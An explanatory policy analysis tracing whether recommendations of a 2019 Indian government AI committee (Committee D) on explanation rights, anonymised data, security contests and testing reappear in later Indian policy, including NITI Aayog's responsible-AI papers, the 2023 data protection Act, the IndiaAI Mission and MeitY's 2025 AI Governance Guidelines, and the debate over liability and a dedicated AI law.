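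Committee D's wording fairly clearly covers general information about how a system works, but it only allows a person affected by a decision to ask for the individual reason. Suppose a state government uses software to find families who no longer qualify for subsidised food, and it cancels a woman's ration card. The state could publish a page explaining that the software checks cardholders against the register of car owners, but this wouldn't tell her why she lost her card. To prove the mistake, she needs to know that the software matched her to a particular car, which belongs to another woman with the same name.

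People affected by a public authority's administrative decisions already had some legal help, because the Right to Information Act, 2005 requires the authority to give them its reasons. A customer turned down by a private lender's software could not use that provision, so a binding right to reasons would have made the most difference in private lending, hiring and insurance. The draft data protection bill didn't include one. The committee that drafted the bill had considered and rejected a right to object to decisions made entirely by machine.

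Committee C's report gives the main technical objection to a right to explanation, which is that it can be impossible to trace how some algorithms reached a result because they have hundreds of millions of adjustable parameters and may change continually with new data. The report proposes that governments decide which uses need an explainable algorithm. That is sensible for choosing a system, but many people who receive a bad decision need something simpler than a full trace. For example, a lender can rerun an application with a higher income and tell the customer that 30,000 rupees a month would have been enough, where 24,000 was not. This explanation is incomplete, and it can mislead if other changes would also have altered the result, but it lets the customer notice if the lender has recorded the wrong income.

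Committee C recommended a five-part accountability scheme in which organisations would adopt internal policies, train their staff, check their own work, let individuals participate, and provide remedies backed by outside enforcement. A regulator that examines these processes can find problems that no single customer would notice, such as a lender rejecting one community far more often than another. But a lender with excellent procedures can still get one person's income wrong, and that person is usually the first to notice.

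## How much of the report reached later Indian policy?

Several of Committee D's ideas appear in later Indian policy, but no later document is confirmed to cite its report. A citation would be the best evidence of influence. A similar proposal without one is much weaker evidence, because experts who study the same problem often reach the same answer, though officials may also use a report's ideas without mentioning it. Where a later document has no similar proposal, the report probably had no effect on it.

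### NITI Aayog's papers on responsible AI

The consultations behind NITI Aayog's *Responsible AI* (2021) lasted 15 months and began around November 2019, a few months after Committee D's report came out. NITI Aayog thanked MeitY for its input and could easily have known about the report. But neither the paper's text nor its 65 footnotes mention the committee. NITI Aayog cited Singapore's model framework, the European Union's ethics guidelines and a draft White House memo instead.

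The paper has a lot in common with Committee D's advice. Its seven principles, which NITI Aayog based on the Indian Constitution, include equality, transparency, and privacy and security. A more practical self-assessment guide at the end advises agencies that buy AI to state in the tender who is responsible for errors, what fairness goals the system must meet and how much explanation people will need. It also suggests making personal data coarser so that nobody can identify individuals, as in the earlier example of grouped hospital records.

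NITI Aayog also described a purchase that did roughly what Committee D wanted, though it did not connect the two. The National Health Authority, which runs a public health insurance scheme, hired a firm to build an AI system that flags suspicious claims from hospitals. It reserved 8% of the bid evaluation for how well the product could use feedback to reduce false alarms and handle errors. Part of the payment depended on the ratio of true positives to total cases. A vendor could improve that ratio by flagging only the most blatant frauds, so the authority also set a minimum for the number and value of real frauds the system had to find. A flag never stopped a patient's treatment, but the hospital was not paid until the authority had resolved its queries.

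A second paper, NITI Aayog's *Enforcement Mechanisms for Responsible #AIforAll*, was a draft open for comment until 15 January 2021. NITI Aayog suggested hackathons and open challenges to find tools for responsible AI, which is similar to Committee D's idea of security contests. It wanted private firms to start with voluntary self-regulation, but thought the government could require high-risk uses to follow set standards, with an independent audit where the risk justified one. It also proposed that an ethics committee review each public purchase of AI, with members including a lawyer, a social scientist and someone from the affected community.

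That draft doesn't mention Committee D either, so NITI Aayog's two papers fit the pattern of making similar proposals without citing the report. At least some of the similarity comes from NITI Aayog's own earlier work, since it traced its proposed oversight body to its 2018 strategy, which came out a year before the committee's report.

### Security research, data protection and standards

The Principal Scientific Adviser's task force on cybersecurity for AI covered the same two security topics as Committee D, and its test bed and shared datasets would have suited the committee's contests. But security researchers in many countries already divided the field into these two topics, so the overlap is poor evidence that the task force borrowed from Committee D.

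Indian statutes don't normally cite expert reports, so citations can't show whether the report influenced the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, which Parliament passed in August 2023. The Act grew out of the Srikrishna Committee's work, but it left out that committee's definition of anonymisation and its plan for an authority to set the standard. It covers only data about people who can be identified, so properly anonymised hospital records fall outside it, but it doesn't specify how much a hospital must remove from a record. The Act exempts research and statistics that follow government standards, as long as nobody uses the data to make decisions about a particular person.

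Nothing in the Act follows from Committee D's advice on anonymisation or explanation, and people have no right under it to an explanation of an automated decision. The Act also provides for removing the IT Act's compensation clause for careless handling of data. Companies can be fined up to 250 crore (2.5 billion) rupees, but the money goes to the state, not to the person whose records leaked.

The government tried another route to sharing data. According to MeitY's *Report on Non-Personal Data Governance* (2022), an expert committee examined the legal basis on which India and its communities could claim rights over non-personal data. The committee published a draft on 12 July 2020, received more than 1,500 responses and revised its proposals. This idea was considerably more ambitious than Committee D's, which was only that public agencies should share data more willingly.

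Standards bodies came closer to Committee D's advice on testing. In July 2023 the Telecommunication Engineering Centre, the standards body of the telecoms department, published a voluntary standard for assessing and rating the fairness of AI systems. Testers assess the risk of bias, then choose measures and thresholds, then run the tests. The bank in the earlier loan example would decide before seeing any results whether to compare all applicants or only those who would repay.

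The Bureau of Indian Standards has also adopted ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard on how organisations manage AI. A certificate under it covers a firm's procedures, such as who reviews risks and how often, so a certified firm could still use an unfair lending model. International experts wrote the standard, so it need not reflect Committee D's work.

### The IndiaAI Mission and the 2025 Guidelines

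The government launched the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 to improve access to computing power, data and skilled people, according to PRS Legislative Research's *Standing Committee Report Summary* (2026). Its data platform, AIKosh, had 1,500 datasets from 34 organisations by the end of August 2025. By February 2026, MeitY put the figure above 9,500. Contributors control who can use their data and how. This makes it safer to share a sensitive dataset but doesn't anonymise it, so a hospital may still need the kind of help Committee D had in mind. AIKosh looks more like Committee A's proposal for a shared national hub.

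MeitY set up a subcommittee on AI governance on 9 November 2023 and published its report on 6 January 2025, according to the Centre for Internet & Society. The subcommittee wanted a technical secretariat to develop accountability measures and a database of AI incidents. In *India's Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development* (2025), the Internet Governance Project objected that many organisations already had such measures and databases, and advised MeitY to use them. The subcommittee also proposed transparency commitments for widely used systems, among other measures, according to Storyboard18's *MeitY releases AI governance guidelines report*. This report also contains ideas similar to those in the Committee D report, but no confirmed citation of it.

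The subcommittee's report received more than 2,500 submissions, and in July 2025 MeitY appointed a drafting committee to review them and write the final AI Governance Guidelines. Neither the recommendations nor the action plan mentions Committee D. The drafting committee's account of its background starts in 2023, with an advisory group under the Principal Scientific Adviser. It did credit a committee set up by the Reserve Bank of India (RBI) for the seven principles it adapted. Since the drafters named that earlier Indian source, it is less likely that they relied heavily on Committee D without naming it.

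The IndiaAI Safety Institute, set up by the government under the IndiaAI Mission, is the closest equivalent to Committee D's independent testing organisation. MeitY's drafting committee wanted it to test systems, draft standards and train officials. But the institute is not independent of the government, and it mainly advises rather than certifies. Its more obvious models are the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States announced in November 2023. The drafting committee also wanted the Indian institute to represent the country in the international network of such institutes.

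The table compares Committee D's recommendations, as Chronicle India summarises them, with those in MeitY's Guidelines.

| Subject | Committee D, 2019 | AI Governance Guidelines, 2025 | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber defence | Develop AI tools for defence and study new weaknesses in AI | Use CERT-In to monitor weaknesses in AI and support AI tools that detect threats | Close |
| Testing and certification | Have an independent organisation create resources for testing and certifying ethical features | Have the AI Safety Institute test systems and standards bodies develop certification standards; encourage self-certification | Partial |
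| Liability | No recommendation in the summary | Base liability on function, risk and due diligence; clarify the IT Act | Nothing to compare |
| Anonymised data | Build infrastructure and encourage public agencies to share | Develop frameworks for sharing anonymised data and offer incentives to contribute | Close |
| Procurement | Use contracts to promote good practice on security and privacy | Train officials to manage purchases of AI | Partial |
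| Explanation | Inform people so that they can seek explanations | Design systems with clear explanations, where feasible, and require complaint channels | Close |

The cybersecurity proposals are probably the most alike, because both committees wanted to defend networks with AI and to find weaknesses in AI itself. The drafting committee also dealt better with firms hiding their failures, by proposing confidential reporting to a national incident database without the threat of penalties. A bank could then warn others, without risking a fine, that people were fooling its face-matching system.

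There is less evidence of progress on anonymised data. Six years after Committee D asked for infrastructure, MeitY's drafting committee wrote that India still "must" develop frameworks for sharing such data. It also reported that officials often lacked the technical knowledge to evaluate AI purchases. Committee D had largely assumed they had this knowledge in its advice on contracts.

Some important parts of the Guidelines have no counterpart in Chronicle India's summary. The drafting committee discussed the risk of losing control of AI systems and recommended human review at critical points. It suggested automatic circuit breakers where machines act too fast for human review, as in automated share trading.

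### Other explanations for the similarities

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted its AI principles in May 2019. In June the G20, which includes India, endorsed principles drawn from them. They cover fairness, transparency, security and accountability. One aim is to let people harmed by an AI system's decision understand and challenge it, which is very close to Committee D's advice on explanation. The committee may have finished its draft before May, but anyone writing Indian policy after July 2019 could have taken the idea from either source, and the OECD's text was much better known.

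The January 2025 report is especially likely to have had outside influences. Mondaq's *AI Governance Guidelines* criticised the subcommittee for relying heavily on broad global principles such as transparency and accountability. It called for the subcommittee to state more clearly which aspects of AI needed regulation, as a 2005 expert committee on the IT Act had done by identifying specific problems such as electronic contracts and data breaches.

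Some Indian regulators had also started work on AI before Committee D reported. In January 2019 the securities regulator, SEBI, told stockbrokers and exchanges to report the AI systems they used, as NITI Aayog recorded. SEBI wanted an inventory to guide later policy.

People who worked on more than one policy document may also have carried ideas between them. MeitY's roster for Committee C lists Debjani Ghosh, president of Nasscom in 2019, as an invited member, and she later served on both the subcommittee and the 2025 drafting committee. Balaraman Ravindran of IIT Madras, who chaired the drafting committee, had earlier helped NITI Aayog with its 2021 paper. No member of Committee D is confirmed to have had a similar later role. Its chair, Rajat Moona, is not on the 2025 list, but one of the ten unnamed members could have served later.

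### Why MeitY preferred existing law

The drafting committee concluded that India did not yet need a separate AI law, because existing statutes already covered many of the risks. For example, the IT Act and the criminal code can apply to deepfake impersonation, and the data protection law covers training a model on personal data without consent. The committee also preferred to have sector regulators, such as the RBI for banks, oversee particular uses of AI. It worried that licences and mandatory approvals would hold back a young industry. Voluntary measures would provide evidence about which duties worked, and regulators could make some of them compulsory later.

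The committee found gaps that called for targeted amendments. For example, Indian law bans prenatal tests to find out the sex of a foetus, because some parents would abort girls. AI that reads medical images could reveal the sex from a scan ordered for another reason, so the committee wanted a review of that law. It also suggested changes to copyright and data protection law.

Liability law needed the most work. The safe harbour in section 79 of the IT Act protects an intermediary from liability only if it does not start the transmission, choose the recipient or modify the content. A forum can generally meet these conditions when a user falsely posts that a local doctor has a criminal conviction, but a company whose chatbot makes up the same claim probably cannot. The drafting committee thought the safe harbour would not apply to many systems that generate or modify content, and it wanted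 Parliament to amend the Act to define the roles of developers, deployers and users.

The committee favoured graded liability, which depends on what each party did, how much risk it could foresee and how careful it was. In the earlier case of the missed tumour, a developer that knew its software performed badly on scarred lungs would bear more liability, as would a hospital that ignored the warning. But the committee gave no formula for dividing damages, so if a court awarded the patient 4 million rupees, the Guidelines would not help it decide how much each of them should pay.

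They are also vague about accidents that happen despite reasonable care. The committee noted the RBI committee's advice to be "tolerant" of first-time or one-off errors in finance, while stressing the rule of law. Tolerance makes some sense when a regulator is deciding on a fine, but it would be a poor reason to refuse compensation, since software's first mistake can injure a patient as badly as a later one.

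Menon and colleagues, writing for the law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas (2026), have suggested more specific changes, including letting courts presume causation in some cases and order firms to disclose evidence. Both would help the tumour patient, who otherwise has to prove what happened inside software she can't examine. They also suggest considering a safe harbour for certified systems. Certification would then matter far more than it did in Committee D's proposal, because a certificate could protect a developer from a claim. If the certification test missed the fault because it did not check scarred lungs separately, the patient might lose her case as a result.

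### The debate over a dedicated AI law

Officials disagreed about regulation well before the Guidelines came out. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) found that a member of the Prime Minister's Economic Advisory Council had called for "proactive regulatory intervention", and that an official involved in AI policy thought MeitY was not doing enough about the risks. The government as a whole was cautious and still trying to build a consensus.

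In its report of 30 March 2026, Parliament's Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology called on the government to explore a comprehensive AI law. *Impact of Emergence of AI and Related Issues* (Toppo, 2026) summarises the report, which looked at AI across many parts of the government, including finance, defence, power and agriculture. Ministries normally reply to such committees but do not have to accept their advice. The government was also working on a Digital India Act to replace the IT Act, which could settle some liability questions without a separate AI statute.

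Much of the disagreement is about how many separate amendments India would need. For example, there are several steps to giving people a right to know why a computer rejected them. The RBI could require banks to give loan applicants reasons, but job and insurance applicants would each need a rule from a different authority, and no single regulator supervises hiring across private industry. One AI law could cover all of these applicants. But it would have to work for a bank, a hospital and a small firm sorting job applications, and might be too vague to enforce or too expensive for the small firm. A short law limited to a few rights, such as the right to reasons and the right to appeal, would avoid some of this difficulty.

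MeitY's position had changed little by February 2026, when it repeated in an explainer that current laws could deal with many of the risks, but called a review of the gaps urgent. It did make some binding rules that year, using powers under the existing Act to amend the IT Rules and shorten the deadlines for platforms to take down harmful AI-generated content. In *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), Chambers and Partners likewise described Indian law as mainly extending established principles to AI, and expected more AI-specific duties over time.

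The drafting committee wanted a new AI Governance Group to study the legal gaps, with advice from a Technology and Policy Expert Committee. The February explainer still listed setting up both bodies as a short-term task. MeitY's list of expertise for the expert committee covers engineering, law, public administration and national security. It does not mention consumer or civil-society groups, although NITI Aayog's earlier draft on enforcement had proposed including civil society on a similar body.
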